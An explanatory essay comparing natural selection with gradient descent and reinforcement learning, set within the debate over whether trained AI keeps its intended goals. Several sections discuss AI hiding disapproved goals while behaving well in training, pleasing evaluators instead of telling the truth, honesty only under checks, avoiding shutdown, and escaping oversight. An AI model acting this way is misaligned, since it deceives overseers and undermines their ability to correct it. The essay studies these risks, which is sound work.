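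Unlike genes, gradient descent can also act on a network after concepts have formed. A language model has usually learned about kindness in pretraining, before developers train its conduct. Because the gradient passes through whichever weights represent kindness, this later training can strengthen their effect on behaviour without anyone knowing where they are. The obstacle Turner describes therefore does not apply to the later stages of training, although developers may still have only a crude training signal. This gives optimists a reason to think that training could instil a chosen value more precisely than evolution did.

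However, a model can represent a concept that has little influence on what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that predicting what drunk people will say doesn't require being drunk, and they think a model can likewise predict friendly behaviour without being friendly. The same is true of unwelcome traits such as fear of death. A language model has learned from many descriptions of that fear, but being able to describe it is not evidence of a survival drive.

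In humans, too, having a concept did not make it the main motive. Our ancestors could recognise their grandchildren, and having more of them was close to what selection favoured, yet few people organise their lives around having as many as possible. In a language model, training will strengthen the influence of kindness only if kindness scores better than the alternatives. One alternative is to work out what evaluators want to see, which a model trained on human text will also have learned a good deal about.

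## Credit assignment per weight and per step

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a system, or which of its actions, caused a good or bad result. When a network makes an error, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error. Natural selection has no equivalent calculation for each gene. If an animal has thousands of useful genes and one harmful one, its number of offspring reflects their combined effect. If gradient descent solves credit assignment better than selection does, training might remove side effects that evolution could not, including dangerous ones.

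### How backpropagation divides up an error

For the toy network described earlier, with an input of 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the gradients were −4 for w₁ and −2 for w₂. Backpropagation finds them by starting at the output, which is 2 too low, so the error changes at a rate of −2 per unit of output. Since w₂ multiplies the hidden unit's value of 1, its gradient is −2 × 1 = −2. Backpropagation then multiplies the output's −2 by w₂ to get the gradient at the hidden unit, −2 × 1 = −2. Since w₁ multiplies the input of 2, its gradient is −2 × 2 = −4.

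In a larger network, a unit usually feeds many others. The calculation multiplies the gradient passed back from each of them by the weight of the connection, then adds up the products. Each layer reuses the gradients computed for the layer after it, so one backward sweep is enough.

### A million weights

Suppose a mutation changes all the weights of a million-weight network by small random amounts. Its alignment with the gradient is the fraction of its length that lies along the gradient, ignoring sign. For n weights, the average alignment is approximately

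√(2/(πn)) ≈ 0.0008 when n = 1,000,000

If we try the mutation and its mirror image and keep the better one, each step makes only 0.0008 of a step length of progress. Matching one gradient step of the same length therefore takes about 1,250 steps. Each step is almost entirely sideways, in a random direction, and these movements only partly cancel, so the network ends up about √1,250 ≈ 35 step lengths to the side. This drift does no harm on a perfectly straight slope, but near a good solution most sideways movement does. Mutations then have to be smaller, which slows progress further.

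In nature, a mutation usually alters one gene rather than all of them, but this has little effect on the alignment. If every weight matters equally, changing one at a time gives an alignment of 1/√n, or 0.001. Picking the best of a thousand mutations raises the average alignment to only about 0.003. Adding up all thousand, each weighted by its effect on fitness, would raise it to about 0.03. Evolution strategies use this kind of sum, and sexual recombination has a loosely similar effect.

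The gap is much smaller when a search adjusts only a few numbers. With 13 numbers, the average alignment is about 0.23, so four or five steps make as much progress as one gradient step. Selection is therefore at much less of a disadvantage on a trait that depends on a few genes than on a million weights.

### Speed limits on selection

Biologists have also tried to measure how much information selection can add to a population each generation. One bit eliminates half of a set of possibilities. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of parents with 16 offspring. If only two can survive and breed, selection keeps one in eight, which is 3 bits. The essay estimates about 1 bit per generation for mammals, partly because luck also decides who survives. All the genetic variants under selection share that bit.

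The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early calculation of this kind in 1961. A variant that starts at frequency p and spreads to the whole population adds log₂(1/p) bits, so one that starts in 1 of 1,024 individuals adds 10. While it spreads, the individuals that lack it reproduce less. Kimura's limit is

bits per generation = L / ln 2

where L is the resulting loss of average fitness per generation, compared with a population that already has the variant. A loss of 0.2 pays for about 0.29 bits. The calculation assumes a population large enough for chance to matter little, and genes that affect fitness independently.

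In 1995 Robert Worden derived a limit on the information that selection can add to any part of an organism's observable traits. It depends on the selection pressure on that part and is "typically a small fraction of a bit per generation", even with sexual reproduction. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, returns to this result and to a different one that the physicist David MacKay published in 1999. MacKay's model has a genome of G bits, and fitness is the number of bits that are correct. The fitter half of the offspring survive in each generation. Without recombination, the population gains about 1 bit per generation. With recombination, the average gain in correct bits is

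0.62 × √(G · f(1 − f))

where f is the fraction already correct. For a million bits, half of them correct, this is about 310 per generation.

Recombination matters so much because it lets different genes spread or die out separately. In an asexual population, two useful mutations in different lineages compete, and one usually drives out the other. When parents mix their genes, some offspring get both. MacKay's result depends on a large population and bits that each contribute independently, but real genes often work only in certain combinations, which mixing can break up. His figure is also hard to compare with Worden's, because MacKay counts correct bits while Worden measures how narrowly selection confines an organism's traits. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, generalised MacKay's models to help compare genetic algorithms with simple hill-climbing.

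Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit that covers several standard models of a population:

ΔD ≤ k · N · C

D measures, in bits, how far selection has moved the population's genetic make-up from what mutation and chance alone would produce. N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual. C is the expected variation in relative fitness, also in bits. If half the individuals cannot breed and the rest do equally well, C is 1, so a sexual population of 1,000 could gain at most 2,000 bits in a generation. That is not a typical rate, and much of the information may be about the mix of genotypes in the population rather than any one animal's genome.

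Pretraining can supply far more information. When an untrained network chooses among 100,000 possible tokens, each correct token supplies up to log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, so a batch of a million tokens could supply 17 million bits. Each token supplies less as the network improves, because the network can already predict much of the text. Still, the comparison supports the claim in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that a network learns much more from a thousand batches of gradient descent than selection adds to genes over a thousand generations.

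A gradient contains a separate number for every weight, but all of these numbers come from the same data, so the number of weights does not determine how much a network learns from a step. If the only feedback on a long task is a pass or a fail, the gradient for a network with a trillion weights still contains only one bit of information about how well the network did.

### One score for a whole episode

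Reinforcement learning therefore has a second credit problem, which is to find out which of a system's actions led to the result. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the reward-weighted gradient described earlier down by token and subtracts a baseline b from the reward R:

(R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The baseline might be the average reward for other attempts at the same prompt x. The sum covers every token yₜ in the response. If a correct answer earns 1 and the baseline is 0.6, every token has a multiplier of 0.4, whether it helped reach the answer or not. Backpropagation still calculates how each weight should change to make those tokens more likely, but it does not identify which tokens helped.

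The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that easy mathematics problems take a model about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on a hard competition. In one set-up for testing software agents, tasks averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and fails, the basic method penalises dozens of correct later actions as much as the wrong one.

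The amount of information in a pass or fail also depends on how often the model passes. If the pass rate is p, each episode supplies on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is one half, but only 0.08 when p is 1%, because the model nearly always fails and one more failure says little. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the one-bit ceiling to a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The researchers froze an 8-billion-weight model and trained a small add-on with 3 million weights. The add-on learned as well as the full model did under ordinary training, as they had expected from the small amount of information involved.

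Even 3 million weights may be far more than necessary. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues adjusted only 13 numbers to change the behavior of a model whose 7.6 billion weights stayed frozen. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83% after imitation training of the same 13 numbers. The paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers also note that the model may have seen similar problems in pretraining. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same technique, which can shrink a training update to a single number, to calculate guarantees about performance on new problems.

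*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests that a few bits of reward can achieve so much because each one concerns the task itself, whereas most of the huge amount of information supplied by pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task. The essay points out that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, but only in a model that pretraining has already brought close to success. Reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch.

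This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a low bit rate offers little protection against unwanted traits. Choosing one of 1,024 habits that a model already has takes only 10 bits. If a model learned patterns of both deception and honesty in pretraining, reinforcement learning may need very little information to make one of them dominant.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning thus resembles natural selection in how it assigns credit across actions, but not across weights:

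| Process | Credit across genes or weights | Credit across actions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | One result for the whole genome, which recombination helps to separate over generations | One result for a whole life |
| Pretraining | A gradient for every weight | A correct answer for every token |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | A gradient for every weight | One score for a whole episode |
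| Distillation from a teacher model | A gradient for every weight | Feedback on every token |

Developers are working to make the feedback in reinforcement learning more detailed. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit in language models. One approach is to return to the middle of an episode and try a different action. For example, if an agent succeeds in 20% of attempts after a certain tool call and 80% after an alternative, the call lowered its chances by 60 percentage points. Evolution cannot replay an animal's life. Developers cannot always replay an episode either, because they must restore everything that could affect the outcome, including the websites or files the agent was using. Zhang proves that without this restoration, a written record of the episode may not even show whether an action helped or hurt.

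Other methods use a teacher model. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a teacher's preferences to turn a pass-or-fail result into feedback on every token. However, *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that moving a model slightly towards its teacher can lower its expected reward, and uses the outcome to decide how much weight to give the teacher's corrections. As these methods spread, reinforcement learning will look less like natural selection.

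### Costly side effects

Genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together. Suppose a mutation that raises fitness by 5% arises beside a variant that lowers it by 2%. The pair has an advantage of about 3%, so both spread. Biologists call this genetic hitchhiking. Recombination can eventually separate the two, but if they are very close together, the harmful variant may spread to the whole population first.

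Gradient descent largely avoids this problem. If the two effects came from separate weights, a single step would strengthen one and weaken the other. The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa lists sexual recombination and the discreteness of genes among the differences between the two processes. Discreteness matters here because selection can only act on existing versions of a gene, while gradient descent can reduce a weight by any amount.

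One weight can still affect many behaviours, as one gene can affect many traits, and the gradient gives only the combined effect. If strengthening a weight improves arithmetic but slightly worsens translation, training may still strengthen it. But in a large network, training can adjust many other weights to restore the translation, so a harmful side effect is less likely to last than it would be in a genome.

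Something like hitchhiking returns when all the steps in an episode share one score. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that the reasoning behind a correct final answer may include redundant steps and mistakes. Suppose an agent completes a task in 50 steps, one of which needlessly deletes a log file. The reward strengthens the deletion along with the other 49 steps.

This need not last, because training uses many episodes. As Morris and colleagues explain, behaviour that affects the reward is correlated with it, while the effects of irrelevant behaviour cancel out. If deleting the log reduces the success rate from 60% to 55%, about 780 episodes with the deletion and 780 without it would make the difference twice as large as its standard error. Training on many more episodes than that would tend to remove the habit. But if the agent deletes the log every time, there are no episodes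 without the deletion for comparison, and the habit can persist even though it lowers the success rate.

Precise credit assignment gives some reason to doubt that trained systems will keep wasteful evolved traits, such as picking fights that gain nothing. But a trait counts as wasteful here only if it lowers the training score. If a system deletes a log file that the file's owner needs, and the deletion does not affect the score, training does not discourage it.

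The same reasoning gives less reason to expect kindness in AI. Suppose people are generous to strangers partly because selection favoured generosity towards relatives and neighbours and never separated the two. An AI agent trained to maximise a shop's profits could learn to separate profitable generosity from unprofitable generosity, and would then lose the unprofitable kind along with its unprofitable spite. Honesty may be vulnerable in the same way. As part of its argument about general dispositions, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* adds that early humans needed to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. Gradient descent could produce a system that is honest only where dishonesty lowers its score.

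### Hidden motives

Quintin Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose are more optimistic in their essay *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of AI causing human extinction at about 1%. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* quotes one of their arguments, about an AI that is secretly planning to kill someone. They argue that the plot would need neural circuitry that could be doing something useful, so gradient descent would take this circuitry apart and turn it into circuits that improve performance.

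The argument is strong for circuitry that would be used only in a plot. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so gradually removes anything that training does not maintain. If each step removes 0.003% of an unused weight, about 5% of it remains after 100,000 steps.

But a hidden motive may need little circuitry of its own. An AI that plans well can use the same ability for many goals, and *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* replies that a capable AI could score well in training while pursuing any of a wide range of goals. An AI that wants something its developers would disapprove of may see that behaving well is the best way to get it for now. Its plotting would then raise its training score, so gradient descent would not tend to remove it.

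A model with two weights shows why precise credit does not solve this. Suppose a system decides how strongly to endorse a statement, and its output is

a · T + b · E

T is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. E is 1 if the evaluator believes the statement and 0 otherwise. The right output is T, so an honest system has a = 1 and b = 0. But in training the evaluator is always correct, so T and E are equal, and any weights a and b that add up to 1 give perfect results.

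If training starts at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the two weights always have the same gradient and rise together to 0.4 and 0.6. Backpropagation has calculated each weight's share of the error exactly, but the system still outputs 0.6 instead of 0 for a false statement that the evaluator believes. More training on the same kind of data would not change this, because the error on that data is already zero.

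*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that training on behaviour leaves many aspects of a system's goals undetermined. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* compares confidence in well-behaved AI to confidence in squirrels that have evolved to reproduce. Squirrels reproduce very well, but we can't infer from this whether they would use birth control if they could invent it.

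This reply refutes the claim that precise credit alone rules out unintended goals, but it does not show that bad goals are likely. In the two-weight model, the result depends on the starting weights, and starting at a = 0.9 and b = 0 would have led to a result close to honesty. Pretraining largely determines where a language model's later training starts, and the reply does not establish whether the habits the model learns from human text are closer to honesty or to pleasing the evaluator.

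Developers can also add examples that distinguish the two motives. If the training data include false statements that the evaluator believes, labeled with the correct output of 0, gradient descent will push b to 0 and a to 1. It can do this faster and more precisely than selection can. But someone has to know that those statements are false, and this gets harder as AI systems take on work that people cannot easily check.

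## A chosen training signal and a shifting fitness

Suppose developers reward a chatbot when users enjoy talking to it, and it starts agreeing with people's delusions. Because the developers choose the data and the scoring, they can change the reward, add conversations in which the model gently disagrees, and train it again.

Nobody chooses what counts as fitness. It varies with place, time and rivals, so selection can favour a trait and later remove it, as it did with dark moths. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills other strains and an antidote that protects them from it. Making either one uses energy. Once the unprotected strains are dead, the toxin has nothing left to kill, so bacteria grow faster if they stop making it. The antidote then becomes useless too, and strains without it take over. Since no strain is then protected, making the toxin becomes an advantage again.

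This difference matters for the argument that an AI may not pursue the goal it was trained towards, just as people use contraception although natural selection favoured reproduction. Critics reply that the argument relies on a mistaken description of natural selection, and that the comparison is poor because of the control developers have over training.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

The researcher Kaj Sotala argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a target. He imagines breeding peppered moths for a pale colour. In his simplified version, each moth carries two copies of a colour gene, which comes in a pale and a dark version. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps the moths that look pale enough, which means all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the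 third. Suppose each of these passes on 100 copies of the gene:

| Version of the gene | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (copies after ÷ copies before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The last column shows how strongly the breeder preferred pale moths. It would be odd to say she was aiming at fitness, because whatever she selected would have had the higher fitness by definition. If she bred for dark moths instead, the dark version would have the higher fitness. Sotala points out that the equations are the same when birds choose the moths.

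On this view, selection favoured particular behaviours, such as caring for one's children, and people still do them, so "humans failed to pursue fitness" misdescribes what happened. Sotala thinks training an AI to care about human values looks more like selecting humans to care for their children than like optimising them for fitness. If so, human history is weak evidence that trained goals last. An AI might even keep to its goal better than people do, because selection gave people many competing desires and developers could train an AI for only one. Sotala is wary, though, of drawing strong conclusions about AI from any evolutionary analogy.

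One commenter objects that cause and effect run differently in the wild than in breeding. A breeder's choice of colour determines fitness, whereas in the wild, soot darkens the bark and the common colour depends on which moths survive. Survival and reproduction explain why selection favoured dark moths in one century and pale ones in the next, so they are better candidates for the target of selection than either colour.

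Another commenter points out that a criterion can stay constant while the environment changes. Some animals grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the warm, and selection favours that rule in both climates. In principle, such a rule could cover every circumstance, and it would then amount to leaving as many descendants as possible. No animal follows that rule, because a brain able to work it out would use too much energy and make too many mistakes. This seems a better explanation than Sotala's for why animals don't pursue fitness, since it would hold even if the environment never changed. It also implies that a fixed training signal is not enough to make a system pursue that signal.

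### Contraception and the desire for children

Yudkowsky cites contraception as a case where technology broke the link between human desires and reproduction. Sotala considers it a poor example, because a desire for sex was never enough to keep a child alive. Parents also had to want children, or at least to look after them, and they have always weighed this against other things. He cites anthropologists' reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children, and that among the Ayoreo of Bolivia 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry young children from camp to camp, tend to have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work, have larger families. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is making modern people behave more like foragers again. If so, modern families are small because the same evolved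 preferences are responding to different circumstances.

A critic replied that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a great deal of energy. He added that a man can father hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, with very little effort, yet hardly any man tries. Sotala accepts that infanticide and contraception are not equivalent, but answers that sperm banks did not exist when humans evolved, so selection never favoured donating.

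That is true, but defenders of the evolution analogy claim the same thing. Selection produced desires that suited past conditions, and those desires don't draw people towards a new and much better way to reproduce. As Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the example still gives little evidence about how suddenly a finished system might change, because modern people grew up with contraception.

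### When the reward moves too

Sotala contrasts shifting fitness with training in which the criterion stays the same. The commenter who raised the point about cause and effect agrees that a fixed criterion describes training on labelled pictures, but thinks it fits reinforcement learning less well. When a Go program plays against copies of itself, a tactic that beats weak opponents earns reward early in training and stops earning it once the opponents learn to defend against it.

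Sotala answers that the Go program is rewarded for winning throughout. A program comparable to the bacteria would be rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. But the bacteria could also be described as facing a single criterion, which is to leave more descendants by whatever means currently work. Sotala anticipates this and says that the Go program's rewards consistently push it towards winning positions, whereas selection gave people a mixture of motives, some only distantly connected with having children. This is a real difference in how directly the criterion shaped each system, but it doesn't show whether the criterion changed.

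The more important point in the reply is that the argument about unintended goals does not need a fixed objective. It needs only drives whose results change when conditions differ from those that shaped them. Sotala accepts this version but rejects the stronger claim that human history shows an AI's behaviour will depart from its training beyond recognition.

The commenter thinks the weaker version is enough to produce drastic changes, because some drives can be satisfied in many different ways. People breathe in much the same way everywhere, but curiosity, altruism and fear of death can lead to any action that a person thinks will satisfy those drives. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people with the same drives later learned to make vaccines, set up international organisations and wiped out smallpox. Sotala replies that people in ancient times would have understood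 the motive and might have cheered the doctors, so we would probably be happy with an AI that extended its values in this way.

This is reassuring only if the AI has values like ours to extend. The commenter imagines an AI that makes people happy because unhappy people could switch it off. Once they can't, it behaves very differently, even though its drives, like human drives, have stayed the same.

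### What dog breeding suggests

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with selective breeding rather than natural selection, because breeders also choose which behaviour to reward. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests that humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would probably be both across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond present human abilities.

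Another critic extends the comparison to dogs. Over about ten thousand years, people favoured dogs that behaved well around them. Compared with wolves, dogs now have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces. Breeders could not see these changes and selected only for behaviour and appearance. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the breeds that do are mostly ones selected for aggression. Breeders wanted good behaviour in the places where dogs live and largely got it, so the critic thinks that asking whether dogs maximise their genetic fitness in every possible environment misses the point.

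The critic acknowledges that the comparison fails in several ways. Two of them favour gradient descent, which doesn't have to wait for useful variants to appear and can work with concepts too complex for a dog's genome to encode, such as what people want from a companion. Less encouragingly, gradient descent sometimes produces wide swings in a model's behaviour that have no obvious parallel in people. A superintelligent dog also might not be safe, because it could decide to replace humans with owners who would love it more and play with it more often.

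Breeding can also change things that the breeder doesn't want or doesn't notice. Bulldogs and pugs have the look that breeders chose, but they also have trouble breathing. A staff member at Yudkowsky and Soares's research institute gives the example of the tiger, which is bright orange because its prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection by prey therefore did nothing to make tigers less visible to humans. In the same way, an AI could pass all its developers' tests and still have dangerous properties that the tests don't detect. Another writer objects that this shows only that such properties are possible. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and developers can supply billions of examples, far more than any breeder could. The outcome depends on whether the simplest solution that fits the examples is also the one the developers want.

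The philosopher William MacAskill adds that developers can test a model in a wide range of deliberately difficult situations, look inside it to a limited extent, and train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, a desire that evolution rewarded heavily. These advantages are substantial, but they help only with problems developers can find. Dogs have never been able to take control from their breeders, as Boudry and Friederich's condition of human control implies, but a far more capable AI might gain options it never had in training, including escape from oversight. One commenter compares testing for this to testing how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because the subject would not believe the scenario was real.

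### Correlates of fitness

Soares agrees that natural selection cannot want anything, so there is no fact about what it "really" intended for humans. He doesn't find this comforting, because however we describe what selection favoured, people came to care about things that correlated with it. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. Someone whose goal was genetic fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, and expects readers would too, even if the offer made up for any loss of appeal to mates. He also thinks parents would still love children who somehow exchanged their DNA for silicon.

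Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to Sotala's best example, parental care, in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that people care about children, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but not that people care about genes as such. Whenever technology has offered more of what people like, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction, people have taken it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people would also trade away their genomes for longer, healthier lives if they could. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares describes the general pattern as a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them that became large when technology improved.

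High fitness can result from goals that have nothing to do with fitness. A reader of Soares's argument replies that if humans colonise the galaxy, they will have spread their genes far better than any other animal. They would have, but their reason for going might have been curiosity or profit. The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby reached a similar view in the late 1980s. They rejected the idea that brains calculate genetic fitness, and proposed specialised mechanisms that respond to things that usually accompanied fitness, such as food, mates and kin.

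Soares also makes the stronger claim that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. This seems plausible, but human evolution doesn't show that training must produce such a loose match. Selection could not give early humans a concept of genes, but it did give most of them a strong and fairly direct concern for their children. Developers who can choose a specific signal, and train a model that already understands it, may get something closer to that concern for children.

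### Criteria and goals

A selection criterion determines which variants spread or which behaviour training strengthens. A goal is what a system's choices aim at. In the discussion that CuriousApe11 began, Byrnes notes that a system trained on a reward need not have the goal of maximising it, or even know what the reward is. He adds that one can argue for this without mentioning evolution.

In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still headed for the upper right. The researchers had chosen the training criterion themselves, and it never changed during training.

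One commenter on Sotala's argument thinks the mouse behaved consistently, because it did what it had done in training. He suggests predicting behaviour more from the actions that training strengthened than from the reward, which mainly sets how much each action is strengthened. He cites research in which some systems that learned only from recorded actions performed well even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed. The choice of examples may therefore matter as much as the choice of reward. But the mouse's actions in training fitted "go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right" equally well, so nobody could have predicted from those actions alone which it would do.

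Developers could break the mouse's habit of going to one corner by scattering the cheese during training, since the habit would no longer reliably earn reward. They would still not know whether the mouse was looking for cheese or for anything yellow. Control over the training signal is useful for social traits too, but it has the same limit. Developers can reward an agent for being helpful and truthful instead of for pushing rivals aside, so an AI need not face the pressures that made many animals aggressive. But an agent that only needs people's trust earns the same reward as one that cares about them if both behave the same way in training.

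For many tasks the motive hardly matters, since a correct proof is equally useful whatever led the system to write it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that honesty and friendship are different, because people would not be content with any arrangement that solved the same problems. For example, an agent that tells the truth only because it expects someone to check has no reason to continue when the checks stop.

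## Experiments that compare evolved and gradient-trained networks

Two networks can do a task equally well and still work differently inside. If evolutionary search tends to find one kind of network and gradient descent another, the choice between them could affect a system's traits even when the task and the reward are the same. Researchers have compared the two methods on networks ranging from a few dozen units to several billion weights. In these experiments, "evolution" means a computer search that makes random changes to a network and favours the versions that score well.

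### Early comparisons

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam et al., 2020) proves a match between randomly mutating a network and gradient descent that is exact only when mutations are vanishingly small. In numerical experiments, Whitelam and colleagues still observed the match with mutations and gradient steps of ordinary size.

Larger mutations can lead an evolutionary search to different solutions from those gradient descent finds. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied an evolution strategy that keeps one central network, scores many randomly perturbed copies of it, and moves the centre towards the perturbations that did well. This raises the average score of the copies, which may differ from the centre's own score. Suppose one setting of the weights scores 10 but its perturbed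 copies average 4, while another scores 8 and its copies average 7. The evolution strategy favours the second setting, even though gradient descent on the network's own score would favour the first.

Lehman and colleagues showed the effect on artificial landscapes with two variables. One was a hill with a small hole of zero fitness at the summit. When the perturbations had a typical size of 0.16, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole, because most perturbed copies landed on the high ground around it. With perturbations of 0.002, it stopped at the edge, as ordinary gradient ascent did. On another landscape, the strategy crossed a gap of zero fitness that stopped gradient ascent. On a third, the path to higher fitness steadily narrowed, and gradient ascent followed it to the end while the strategy stopped partway.

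They then trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using the evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. Among networks that walked about equally well, those from the evolution strategy tolerated random changes to their weights much better than the others. This robustness came from averaging over many widely varied copies of a network. Mutation and selection alone did not produce it, since the genetic algorithm also used both, though with much smaller mutations.

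*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that, with enough samples, an evolution strategy's step matches a slope estimate made by comparing each perturbed copy with the original. This is compatible with the humanoid result, because comparing distant points no longer measures the slope at either one.

Kucharavy and colleagues proved the equivalence for algorithms that test each mutation separately and keep the best. Their proof does not cover evolution strategies, which combine the results of many mutations, and it assumes a smooth error surface, tiny steps and an unlimited supply of mutations. They also suggest that tolerance to small changes is more closely related to redundancy, where a network recognises the same feature in several ways, than to success on new examples. If so, a network that tolerates small changes will not necessarily behave well in unfamiliar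 situations.

Their model from population genetics describes a well-adapted organism whose environment has just changed. They argue that the model therefore fits machine learning best when training starts from a network that already performs well, as in fine-tuning. They tested their ideas on handwritten digits.

### Networks that draw the same picture

The clearest evidence that evolved and gradient-trained networks are organised differently inside comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display those values as a picture too.

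Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved thousands of these networks. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more, and the site mutated or crossed the networks that produced them to make the next 15. The networks started small and gained units and connections over the generations. Visitors had no set target and could change direction when they saw something interesting.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took three of the evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and converted each into a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave the same layered design random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps of gradient descent to copy each picture. The resulting pictures looked the same as the originals.

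The evolved skull network and its gradient-trained copy were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later units added features such as the eyes and mouth to both sides at once. In the copy, symmetry appeared only in the output and in none of the 12 earlier layers. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the skull's jaw or make the skull wink, while changing one in the copy distorted the picture and broke the symmetry. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem around without changing the rest of the apple.

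Kumar and colleagues call the copies fractured, because the networks represent one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should vary separately affect each other. They found the same disorder when they used a more common type of unit. They had examined units one at a time, so they also looked for order in combinations of units and found none.

Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the evolved and gradient-trained networks to the order in which features arose. The evolved skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps of the search, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later networks built on that symmetry. Gradient descent trained its network on the whole picture from the start. Kumar and colleagues compare the early symmetry to the two-sided body plan of early flatworms, which many later animals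 inherited.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of evolutionary search. The evolved networks also started small, grew gradually, and were selected by people who had no fixed goal and may well like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues couldn't hold the wiring constant either. They tried gradient descent on the skull network's original, sparser wiring three times, and it failed to reproduce the picture each time.

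An older experiment separates the effect of having a fixed goal from the effect of the algorithm. In 2011 Woolley and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with some Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no people guiding it. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals, which may indicate the same disorder. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the absence of a fixed goal may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, though a network's size is only a rough sign of how well organised it is.

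They also suspect that language models are fractured. OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three attempts it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a single way of adding, or its training may have covered more cases. No evolved language model exists for comparison, so these errors are not evidence that evolution would have done better.

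If social dispositions can fracture in the same way, a model might be honest about familiar subjects and dishonest about others, or seek power only in some settings. That would support Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that evolution was more likely than gradient descent to produce general dispositions.

### Language models tuned by evolution strategies

For years, evolution strategies seemed impractical for language models, because random changes to billions of weights are nearly all sideways. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion, and found that 30 perturbed copies per step were enough. If εᵢ is the random perturbation of copy i, and Zᵢ measures how far that copy's reward lies above or below the group's average, the update is

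θ → θ + α · (1/30) · Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ

where α is the learning rate. Copies that did better than average pull the weights towards their perturbations, and the rest push them away.

The main test was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, a player can reach 950 by calculating 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with the evolution strategy and about 21 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the gradient method that DeepSeek-R1 made popular.

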